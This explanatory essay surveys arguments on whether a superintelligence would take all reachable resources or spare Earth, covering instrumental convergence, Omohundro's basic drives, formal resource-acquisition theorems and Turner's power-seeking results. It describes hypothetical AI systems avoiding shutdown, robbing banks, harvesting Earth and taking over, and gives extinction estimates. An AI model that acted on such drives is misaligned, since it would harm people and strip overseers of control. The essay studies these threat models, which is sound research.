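# Would a superintelligence take everything within reach or conserve it?

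## What is the disagreement about?

A superintelligence is an agent that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every task. Matter and energy limit what any agent can do, so much of the writing on superintelligence concerns how much of both it would take and what would happen to anything in the way. The Sun is the usual test case. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and nearly all the rest passes into deep space. A Dyson swarm, a very large set of collectors orbiting a star, would capture most of the star's light. The closed version is called a Dyson sphere. If a superintelligence could collect the Sun's whole output, what would happen to Earth?

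If the collectors lay inside Earth's orbit and left no gap, visible light would stop reaching the ground. Some of the collectors' waste heat would still reach Earth as infrared, so how cold Earth became would depend on their design. But plants cannot live on infrared, and most animals depend on plants. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online essay, predicts that the biosphere would freeze. A reader who replied to it thought the swarm was much less dangerous than the by-products of rapid industrial growth, which could wreck Earth's climate. The superintelligence might also dismantle Earth for its material. Or it might leave a gap in the swarm to let sunlight reach Earth, and give up that small amount of energy.

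Writers on the subject hold three main positions. On the resource-seeking view, a highly capable agent would by default take everything it could use, including Earth's sunlight, because more energy helps with nearly any goal. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is a standard statement of this view and builds on Stephen Omohundro's earlier account of "basic drives" in AI systems. On the conservation view, advanced minds would limit their growth or protect living worlds. Some expect this for ethical reasons, as in the *Cosmic Stewardship Argument*, and others because fast growth may be unsustainable for any civilization, as in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009). On the sparing view, a superintelligence would probably leave Earth alone even while taking nearly everything else, because it would give up so little by doing so. Redwood Research's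 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defends a cautious version, in which an AI would likely have at least a very small motive to keep humans alive, and that would usually be enough.

### Goals, intelligence and indifference

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom's everyday example is the tax return. People do not normally have a drive to fill one out, but people with very different lives file anyway to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals. The resource-seeking view applies that claim to matter and energy.

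A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might rate staying dry with free hands at 10, staying dry but carrying an umbrella at 8, and getting soaked at 0. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent scores each action by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and carrying it scores 8, so the person carries it. With a 10% chance of rain, leaving it at home scores 9, so the person leaves it.

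Bostrom also proposed the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A navigation app finds the fastest route to a hospital or a casino equally well, and its skill at finding routes doesn't determine the destination. Similarly, Bostrom argues, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to calculate the digits of pi. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

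The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. Someone who expects advanced minds to conserve can therefore accept it, but then needs a reason other than intelligence why the minds that actually arise would care about living worlds. The thesis also does not imply that anything will take the Sun unless it is combined with instrumental convergence.

Indifference, in this debate, means having no preference about the state of something for its own sake, which is easy to mistake for harmlessness. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could spend $77 on a stranger's project without noticing, but the size of his fortune is no reason to expect him to do so unless he wants to. Yudkowsky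 adds that a superintelligence that did want to keep people alive would hardly need a large solar system to do it, because a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would sustain everyone. He is disputing only the inference that Earth is safe because the solar system is big. Whether an AI would care about humans is a separate argument.

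An indifferent agent also doesn't have to choose between Earth and richer energy sources elsewhere. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that the agent can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. Although the Sun holds far more energy, the biosphere is worth harvesting as long as it yields more energy than it takes to collect. Slight caring, a real but very small preference, gives the agent a reason to spare something it would otherwise harvest. In the essay's example, horse numbers fell dramatically after the automobile arrived, and the remaining horses without economic use are there because some people like having them around.

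### How an agent could take almost everything and still spare Earth

The resource-seeking and conservation views make opposite predictions about the cosmos as a whole. The cheap-sparing view concerns only one planet, so it can be true even if the resource-seeking view is true. A reader's comment on the Redwood Research essay sketches a utility function under which both hold. The AI loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 1,000 points for each star it uses for its own purposes, and gains 10 points for each star it hands over to humans. Killing all eight billion people would lose it 8 billion points, as much as it would gain from using eight million stars. If saving humanity means giving up only the Sun, the AI gives up the Sun. It still takes every other star it can reach and never gives humans more than they need to stay alive, because it gains a hundred times as much from using a star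 itself as from handing it over.

The same function can also give the opposite answer. Suppose that the agent could eventually reach 10²⁰ stars and that sparing humanity delayed its expansion enough to lose a billionth of them. That is a hundred billion stars, far more than eight million, so this agent would let everyone die. An agent willing to give up a fixed *share* of its resources for humanity, say two billionths, would spare us. So knowing that the fractional loss is tiny is not enough to tell whether an agent would spare humanity. One also has to know how its concern for humans compares with its desire for stars. The commenter put only about a 1% chance on training leaving an AI with preferences of this kind.

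Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, suggest as a moral ideal preserving Earth and its surroundings for existing life and rebuilding the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. They note that even preserving the entire Milky Way would leave almost all of the accessible cosmos for rebuilding. They don't predict that this will happen, but their proposal shows that expansion is physically compatible with a living Earth. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to harvest the cosmos for resources to defend the planet and to build computers that work out how best to use it.

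Earth would not necessarily be safe from a superintelligence that wanted few resources, either. Redwood Research observes that AI systems with no wish for fast industrial growth might still kill humans as a side effect of their other activities.

### Two meanings of "conserve"

The word "conserve" can mean preservation, which is leaving living worlds intact, or saving, which is keeping matter and energy for later use. American environmental politics split along a similar line a century ago. The National Park Service describes the two sides as seeking the proper use of nature and the protection of nature from use. From 1909 to 1913 these aims conflicted over a plan to dam the Hetch Hetchy valley in Yosemite National Park and supply water to San Francisco. Gifford Pinchot, first head of the US Forest Service, held that conservation "stands for development". John Muir, founder of the Sierra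 Club, wanted the park kept in its original form, and he lost. Durbin, in *Conservation and Preservation*, warns that real policies often fall between the two, but the dam illustrates the conflict because storing the water meant flooding the valley.

A superintelligence that saved energy could treat a planet the same way as one that spent it immediately. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, describe a saver that first expands to gain control of raw materials, then goes dormant while the universe cools. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so a joule allows more computation at lower temperatures. They calculate that waiting could multiply the total computation by as much as 10³⁰.

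A superintelligence that wanted to conserve resources would lose energy by leaving a star alone, because the star burns fuel now and scatters the energy as light too thin to recover. But life on Earth needs the Sun to keep shining. How sharp this conflict is depends on how the superintelligence can get energy from matter. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away less than 0.1% of its mass over its lifetime, so an agent able to turn mass directly into energy would lose little by letting stars shine. An agent that had to rely on fusion would lose more. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only about 0.7% of its mass as energy, so the star burns roughly a tenth of its material to produce that light. Another online essay, *on eating the sun*, describes the Sun as the vast majority of the mass within four light-years and therefore as the best nearby raw material for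 computers. If a superintelligence took the Sun apart for that purpose, leaving a gap in the swarm would not help Earth, because there would be no sunlight to pass through it.

The two aims can also coincide. The Sun brightens as it ages, and Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, puts the end of Earth's present habitability about a billion years away. Life on Earth would therefore eventually die out even if an agent left the planet alone. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, modeled star-lifting, in which a civilization removes mass from the Sun at the rate that keeps Earth's sunlight constant. That rate is about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. A lighter Sun fuses its hydrogen more slowly, so its main hydrogen-burning phase would last 16 billion years if the lifted material left the solar system,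 or 20 billion if it stayed inside Earth's orbit, instead of about 10 billion.

Scoggins and Kipping estimate that star-lifting takes between about 0.03% and 3% of the Sun's power output. Even the lower figure is about 700,000 times the sunlight that falls on Earth. Harry proposes shading Earth from the Sun completely and lighting it with fusion fuel from the giant planets, which could last 9.1 quadrillion years. A mind devoted to preserving Earth for that long would have to gather so much energy, and guard so much fuel, that a distant observer might well take its behavior for resource-seeking.

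### Four outcomes for Earth and humanity

Much of the argument over sparing Earth starts from AI takeover, in which AI systems whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. People who ask whether the AI would "spare us" may have different outcomes in mind. Earth might remain intact, with its oceans, climate and wildlife. Humans might survive on a damaged Earth, for example in shelters after industry had boiled the oceans, or only as emulations, which are computer models of their scanned brains. They might also go extinct.

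AI systems would have to give up more for some of these outcomes than for others. According to Redwood Research, keeping people alive in the flesh would mainly mean delaying industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. Preserving Earth from catastrophic environmental damage would require giving up more, though still probably less than a billionth of the resources that the AI systems could eventually reach. Keeping people only as emulations might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared slightly about human survival, and not at all about forests or oceans, might therefore scan everyone and use up the planet.

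People disagree about whether being emulated or stored as a brain-state counts as survival. Redwood Research treats an emulation as a death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection, and uses "extinction" only for a takeover that leaves every human dead within 300 years. *But why would the AI kill us?* grants that an AI might plausibly store human brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners, but treats this as beside the point for people who ask why it would not just leave them alone. One reader objected that a human zoo run by aliens is pretty much equivalent to an AI taking the rest of the universe and leaving humanity alone.

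Estimates of the odds that AI would kill everyone are guesses, and they vary widely. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this outcome "overwhelmingly more likely", most probably because AI would consume Earth for resources. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would carry about a 25% chance of extinction and kill around half of all people on average. That average includes many scenarios with both mass death and survivors. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts those middle cases. Levin argues that humans would fight back, so industry is unlikely to kill them passively and by accident, and the result would probably be either relatively few deaths or outright extinction.

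## Why would agents with very different goals all seek resources?

Most later writers on the subject start from an argument that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008). By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Two of these are to acquire more resources and to use them efficiently. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have both drives without being programmed to, because they follow from having almost any goal.

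Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot whose only final goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. With more computing power the robot could search more positions, and with more money it could buy chess books and hire tutors. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) concludes that this harmless-looking goal would motivate the robot to break into computers and rob banks. Its utility function counts only chess games, so the bank customers' losses wouldn't lower its score.

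### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro begins by arguing that capable systems would come to maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted score from the umbrella example. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave in March 2008, contains a short version of the argument. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. Rivals can also exploit such inconsistencies with a series of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Competition removes only the weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, but an AI that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to fix the others too.

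Bostrom doubts that the pressure toward consistency is so general. An agent loses little by keeping inconsistent probabilities if it refuses to bet or doesn't expect to meet anyone shrewd enough to exploit them, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

Omohundro identifies the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. He argues that for almost any goal, "having more of these resources allows you to do those goals more sufficiently". This part of the argument does not require an agent's preferences to be perfectly consistent. An agent with a few circular preferences can still work out that a second computer would help it win at chess.

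Resources are also worth more to an agent that gets them early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from using them. Omohundro therefore expects a drive to explore, especially in space, where most resources are. If someone else already holds the resources, the agent has reason to get them by whatever means works best, from trade to theft and murder. Omohundro (2007) wrote in the abstract of another paper on self-improving AI that the acquisition drive "promotes rapid physical expansion and imperialism".

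The efficiency drive would lead an agent to get as much as it can from every joule and atom, which might seem to favor restraint. The agent would look for improvements early, because it only has to discover a better algorithm once to benefit for as long as it runs. It would also move resources to wherever they help most. If an extra hour of computing would win the chess robot three more games when spent on search and only one when spent on memorizing openings, the robot should shift computing to search until an extra hour adds the same number of wins in either use.

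But efficiency makes resources more valuable to an agent whose goal has no upper limit. If the robot wins one game per kilowatt-hour and then doubles its efficiency, each extra kilowatt-hour wins it two games instead of one. Only an agent that needs a fixed amount of something would take less as it became more efficient. An efficient agent would also consider sunlight that falls on a forest wasted unless the forest helped it achieve its goals.

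There are exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. A weak AI might also destroy itself to get out of the way of a stronger AI with the same goals. Omohundro thought that designers could counteract the drives by adding concern for others to the utility function, and that laws and enforcement would help.

### Bostrom's version

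Bostrom made a more guarded claim in 2012. He calls instrumental goals convergent if, across many different final goals and circumstances, "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, illustrates the same point with a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot needs no survival instinct to stay out of a truck's path, because it can work out that it can't fetch the coffee if the truck smashes it. Similarly, an agent can gather matter and energy without being greedy.

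People accumulate far more than they need to live, largely for comfort and status. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no society to impress would still want more than the computers it needs to run its mind, because advanced technology would create new uses for resources and make them easier to obtain. It could use extra matter and energy to think faster and for longer, to create new lives, or to build backups and defenses. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

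Expansion, meanwhile, would become easier. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. Once an agent has built one probe that works, the copies can spread through much of the observable universe with little further effort from the agent. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the agent had only a minor use for each new star. This is why Bostrom expects even an agent that cares only about its home planet to expand.

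He considers two agents that might seem certain to stop. One wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that it had counted correctly and that every paperclip met the specifications. If it was 99.9% sure of success, another round of tests might make it 99.99% sure. Each round adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps testing as long as doing so doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about and no other action has a higher expected utility.

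The other agent is impatient, and values resources less the longer it has to wait for them. Today it would place almost no value on a star it would reach in 100 million years, but it would care just as little about the resources needed to launch a probe at about that time. Suppose the probe uses 1 unit of resources and returns 10, and the agent discounts that era by a factor of a million. Today the agent would value the resources used at a millionth of a unit and the return at ten millionths, so the launch is still worthwhile. Waiting for each probe to arrive lowers the value of the return further, but only by a constant factor.

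Bostrom makes his strongest prediction, unlimited acquisition, only for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. If competitors have already claimed everything within reach, a latecomer may have nowhere to expand. More resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent that lacks efficient space travel or the technology to turn raw matter into something useful. Bostrom also warns that we can know what an agent has reason to acquire without knowing how it would acquire it.

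### When do more options help?

Both arguments depend on the idea that having more options can't hurt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives it a precise form. Let π be a policy, meaning a complete plan for how to act, and let V(π) be its expected value. Suppose that new resources enlarge the set of policies the agent can carry out from Π₁ to Π₂, so that Π₂ contains everything in Π₁. Then

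sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁,

where "sup" is the highest value that the agent can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The proof is that the agent can ignore its new options and do what it would have done before.

This is much weaker than a proof that agents will seek resources. The two sides are equal when the new resource is useless. The inequality also applies only if the agent gives up nothing to get the resource and nothing else changes. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and may provoke others to respond, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes only that resources can be instrumentally valuable for some objectives in some environments. To predict that an agent will take a resource, one has to show that the agent would gain more from having it than it would lose by getting it.

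### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model that includes those costs. Both were working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They divide the universe into *n* regions, such as Earth and the asteroid belt. Each region *i* has a state sᵢ, which describes everything in it. At each time step the agent chooses an action aᵢ for every region, and a fixed rule Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ) gives that region's next state.

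The agent also has a pool of resources that it divides among the regions. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and another rule determines the resources it gets back. Resources can be energy or matter, but also machines and techniques. A technique for smelting ore, for example, lets the agent turn ore into metal. The model can also represent space travel by giving the agent no influence over a distant region until it has used the resources needed to get there. The agent can always do nothing, which uses no resources.

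The agent's utility function is a sum over regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The total depends only on the final state. The agent knows all the rules and chooses a plan that leads to the highest possible total. It is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is constant, meaning that the region adds the same amount to the total whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it gives the agent no new resources. Painting a desert blue is null, but mining it for silicon is not. Null actions can still be harmful, since an agent could rebuild a whole continent with them as long as it gained no resources by doing so.

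A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that always returns whatever resources the agent puts in and, at least once, yields something new. The term is meant to cover investments such as solar panels, which take energy to make and later collect more. But the definition requires the agent to get its resources back at every time step, so solar panels qualify only if a step is long enough for them to return the energy used to make them. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no initial resources. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves idle.

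### The three theorems

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and there is a cheap lunch in *i* compatible with one of its optimal plans. Then at least one optimal plan includes a non-null action in *i*.

To see why, suppose an optimal plan *b* uses only null actions in region *i*, and plan *c* adds the cheap lunch to it. After every step, the agent has at least the resources it would have had under *b*, because it gets back everything it borrows for the cheap lunch. It can therefore take the same actions in every other region, and those regions end up the same. Since the agent doesn't care how region *i* ends up, U(c) = U(b), and *c* is optimal too. A free lunch requires no borrowing, so it is compatible with every plan, whatever the agent wants elsewhere.

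Theorem 1 shows only that harvesting the region leaves the agent no worse off, so the agent might be equally satisfied with a plan that left the region alone. Theorem 2 adds the condition that the resources are useful.

**Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from the regions other than *i* without taking anything from *i*. Let *b* now be a plan for those other regions that uses resources from *i*, and suppose a compatible cheap lunch supplies those resources in time. If the agent is indifferent to *i* and U(b) > u, then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in *i*.

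The proof compares the agent's total utility with and without harvesting region *i*. Because the agent is indifferent to the region, the region contributes the same constant uᵢ either way. The agent can get U(b) + uᵢ by harvesting the region. If it takes only null actions there, it gets no resources from the region and can get at most u + uᵢ, which is less. A plan that does not harvest the region therefore cannot be optimal.

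**Theorem 3.** Now suppose that the agent does care about region *i*. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of Uᵢ, which is the most that the region's condition could ever matter to the agent. If the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold and

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ,

then every optimal plan still includes a non-null action in *i*.

The proof uses the worst case for harvesting, in which harvesting leaves the region in the state the agent likes least and null actions leave it in the state the agent likes most. The agent then gets U(b) + min Uᵢ by harvesting and at most u + max Uᵢ otherwise. These regional scores differ by Δuᵢ, so harvesting is still better if U(b) exceeds u by more than Δuᵢ.

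U(b) − u is what the agent gains elsewhere by using the region's resources. The agent will leave the region unharvested only if it values the region's condition at least that much. Theorem 3 therefore extends the resource-seeking view beyond indifferent agents. An agent with a slight preference for keeping a forest will still cut it down if it values the wood more.

The same inequality also shows that a slight preference for preserving a region could be enough to protect it. The preference only has to outweigh what the agent would gain from that region, however much it gets from all the others. Suppose an agent can score a trillion without touching Earth and a trillion and one by harvesting it. Harvesting Earth adds only 1, so a preference worth 2 for a living Earth over a stripped one could protect it, even though 2 is a tiny fraction of the agent's total.

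### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their results with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but a 1 may be worth more in some regions than in others.

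Suppose region *h*, where humans live, has four bits, all set to 1, and each 1 there is worth *w* to the agent. The rest of the universe has four bits, all set to 0, and each 1 there would be worth 1. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent strips *h*, it burns all four bits there, gains four units of energy and uses it to flip all four bits elsewhere, for a total of 4. If it leaves *h* alone, it has to get its energy elsewhere. The best it can do is burn two of the four 0s and flip the other two, for a score of 2. It also keeps the four 1s in *h*, worth w each, so its total is 2 + 4w. A third option is to burn two of the bits in *h* and one elsewhere, then flip the remaining three, for a total of 3 + 2w.

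| Value of each 1 in *h* | Strip *h* | Burn half of *h* | Leave *h* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

The agent strips *h* when 4 > 2 + 4*w*, that is, when *w* is below one half. At exactly one half it has no preference, and above one half it leaves *h* alone. Stripping part of *h* is never the only best choice. So an agent that values each human bit at 0.4, nearly half as much as it values any other bit, still strips all of *h*.

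Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. Without energy from *h*, the agent can get u = 2 from the other bits, and with that energy it can get U(b) = 4. The condition of *h* can change the agent's total by at most 4w. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent burns bits in *h* if 4 > 2 + 4w.

Making the rest of the universe richer doesn't change the threshold if the agent can still use the energy. With 1,000 zeros elsewhere instead of four, the agent can score 500 there without touching *h*. If it also burns the four bits in *h*, it needs to burn only 498 elsewhere and can set the remaining 502 to 1. Stripping *h* still gains it 2, so *h* is still safe only if *w* is at least one half. This result counters the claim that space is too rich for Earth to matter. But if there were only four bits elsewhere and all were already 1, the agent would have no use for more energy. An agent indifferent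 to *h* might then strip it or leave it, and any positive *w* would protect it.

Theorem 3 does not guarantee that an agent will spare a region if it cares about the region enough to fail the inequality. The agent must also prefer the region's present state to its stripped state. Suppose that all four bits in *h* begin as 0 and *w* is 0.75. The condition of *h* could now matter to the agent by as much as 3, which is more than the 2 it gains from stripping, but it strips *h* anyway. It has enough bits to end up with four 1s in total, and it would rather have them where each is worth 1 than in *h*. It would value 1s in *h*, but *h* has none for stripping to remove.

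Caring more about *h* doesn't necessarily make the agent leave it alone, either. Suppose *h* reads 1, 0, 1, 0, the people there want to keep that pattern, and each 1 in *h* is worth 2 to the agent. The agent burns three of the four bits elsewhere, uses two units of energy to turn the 0s in *h* into 1s, and uses the last unit on the remaining bit elsewhere. Its total is 9, compared with 6 for leaving the pattern alone. Every action it takes in *h* is null, so it hasn't harvested the region, but it has destroyed the pattern. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, whatever its weights, their agent does not leave *h* alone, because it burns nearly every bit there or sets it to 1. The only exception is a region that already looks the way the agent wants, as *h* does in the table.

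An agent may also spare a region that it values less than others. Suppose there are three bits, each in its own region. The first is a 1 and is worth 1 to the agent. The second and third are 0s that would be worth 2 and 3 if flipped to 1s. The agent wants to flip the third bit and has to burn one of the others for energy. If it burns the first, its total is 3. If it burns the second, it keeps the 1 it already has and its total is 4. So whether the agent destroys something depends on what else it could burn, as well as on how much it values that thing.

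### How far the theorems apply to real agents

The model's agent is a perfect maximizer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no realistic system could be one, and that their result may reveal little about which plans a limited algorithm would find. They still expect a powerful approximate maximizer to strip a region of its resources if it can work out how. That is plausible, but the theorems don't establish that future AI systems will be even approximate maximizers. That claim depends on Omohundro's argument about circular preferences, and Bostrom's doubts about bets and inconsistent probabilities weaken that argument.

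The theorems also apply to one utility function at a time, while Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of goals. The model doesn't show how many goals a region's resources would be useful for. The authors think most agents would have strong incentives to acquire them, but this is their interpretation of the result. Later work has tried to make the general claim precise. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim but questions how much it predicts. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad critically examines this model among other results.

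Another assumption is that the regions are independent, meaning that what the agent does in one has no direct effect on another. The Sun and Earth are not independent, because an agent that took no action on Earth could still freeze it by collecting the sunlight before it arrived. They would therefore have to be treated as a single region. The agent would gain far more from harvesting that region than from harvesting Earth alone, so it would have to care far more about the region's condition to leave it untouched. But taking most of the sunlight and letting Earth's share through would also count as harvesting the region, so Theorem 3 can't be used to tell whether Earth would survive the harvesting.

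The theorems assume that utility is a sum over regions, so the value of one region can't depend on what happens in the others. If every star is its own region, this assumption excludes an agent that would give up a fixed share of its resources to save humanity, because the number of stars it would sacrifice for Earth grows with the number it has. The theorems therefore don't determine what such an agent would do.

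The agent also faces no uncertainty, and adding some could change its behavior in either direction. An agent unsure what Earth might be useful for could have reason to wait before destroying it. But uncertainty is also the only reason Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps gathering resources after its 32nd paperclip. The agent in the model has no reason to hurry, either, because only the final state counts. It could leave Earth until last and score just as well, whereas Omohundro expects a race to get resources first.

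Finally, the model has no rival agents. If a region contains people, their behavior is part of the rule that determines how the region responds to the agent's actions. The agent can predict their response exactly, and they can't bargain with it or surprise it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this setup to answer writers who expect AI systems to cooperate because trade is useful. Their agent trades with humans only if it gets more that way than by taking what they have, and they argue that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage over humanity might well get more by taking. In the model, whether trading or taking gets the agent more depends on the numbers chosen.

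The authors did not intend their results to be surprising, and expected them to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems make it harder to argue that an indifferent superintelligence would ignore Earth. Someone who thinks so has to show that harvesting Earth would use more resources than it yields, or that the agent would have no use for what it gained. The authors find the first implausible, given how much energy Earth offers in sunlight and living matter. They think designers could avoid the problem either by not building powerful agents that maximize a utility function or come close to doing so, or by giving such agents goals that make them value the places where humans live, in ways that humans would want.

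## Would every capable agent want as much as it can get?

Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become one. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) to show that an agent can be better off with a resource and still have no good reason to pursue it. Getting the money takes time that the person may prefer to spend on other things, and the attempt may fail.

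*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) divides Bostrom's argument into claims that need separate support. Goal realization is the claim that some things, such as resources, would help agents achieve many different goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, for example by taking all of the Sun's light and freezing Earth.

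*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the question of what counts as "promoting" a goal in Bostrom's argument. Even goal realization depends on the answer. Buying a lottery ticket makes a person slightly more likely to become rich, but few people would call it a step toward wealth.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many goals, but wouldn't rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This shows that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help achieve the agent's goals, but the example depends on those other values. An agent that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would have no such reason not to rob the bank.

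One might also reply that getting resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for people. Gallow objects that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know what the downsides are for an agent without knowing its desires. This is true of only some downsides. Greater skill makes a robbery quicker and less likely to fail, whatever the robber wants, but it doesn't make robbery more acceptable to an agent that dislikes stealing.

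### A theorem about most reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent's next state depends only on its present state and its action. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a plan that earns as much reward as possible.

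In a simplified version of their example, a robot stands in a corridor. It can switch itself off, go left or go right, and it can't come back. It can stay forever in one place on the left or in either of two places on the right. The robot wants the highest average reward over an unlimited future, so only where it ends up matters.

Suppose the four end points (off, L, R₁ and R₂) are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 orders, and each end point is worth the most in 6 of them. The robot should therefore switch itself off in 6 cases, go left in 6 and go right in 12. It avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases, although its reward function never rewards survival itself.

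"Most" has a special meaning here. Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and list every function that assigns the same numbers to the states in any order. "Most" functions favor going right if at least as many on the list favor right as favor left. The theorem holds for any set of numbers. For example, if one end point is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the list has four functions, and only one of them favors switching off.

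The proof pairs each reward function that favors left with a different one that favors right, made by swapping the rewards of L and R₁. The functions that give R₂ the highest reward also favor right, but they have no left-favoring partner, so more functions favor right than left.

The more places an agent can end up, the fewer reward functions favor shutting down. Turner and Tadepalli prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that at least three-quarters of reward functions favor avoiding shutdown in the original example, where the earlier theorem guaranteed only half. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

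The result also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If the robot cared only about the reward at its next step, it would compare the left entrance with the right and ignore what lay beyond them. With random rewards, it would be equally likely to choose either.

### How much is another option worth?

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of the best reward per step that the agent could get from then on:

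POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the total value of the best policy starting from state *s*, and R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with one now. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step.

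If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A robot that can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

With *k* places to choose from, the power is k/(k + 1). Going from one place to two adds about 0.17, but going from 99 to 100 adds only about 0.0001. So on average an agent with rewards like these would give up a lot to avoid shutdown but almost nothing to get its hundredth option. Other distributions of rewards would give different numbers, but the example shows that an agent can value keeping its options open without wanting every possible option.

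Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Their theorem isn't directly about resources, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

Keeping options open can also protect things. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce the robot's options. An agent might put off dismantling Earth for the same reason, but it could still dismantle it later.

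Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent, the agents in the theorem plan perfectly in a finite world they can see completely. But a system doesn't need to plan perfectly to notice that it can't finish a job after it's switched off, so the argument about shutdown is more likely to apply to real systems than the exact proportions are.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues defend the wrong claim. They define power as being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which is as useful for helping humanity as for harming it. An agent might avoid shutdown to save the whales, for example. To show that an agent would pursue its goals catastrophically, one also has to show that those goals require disempowering people.

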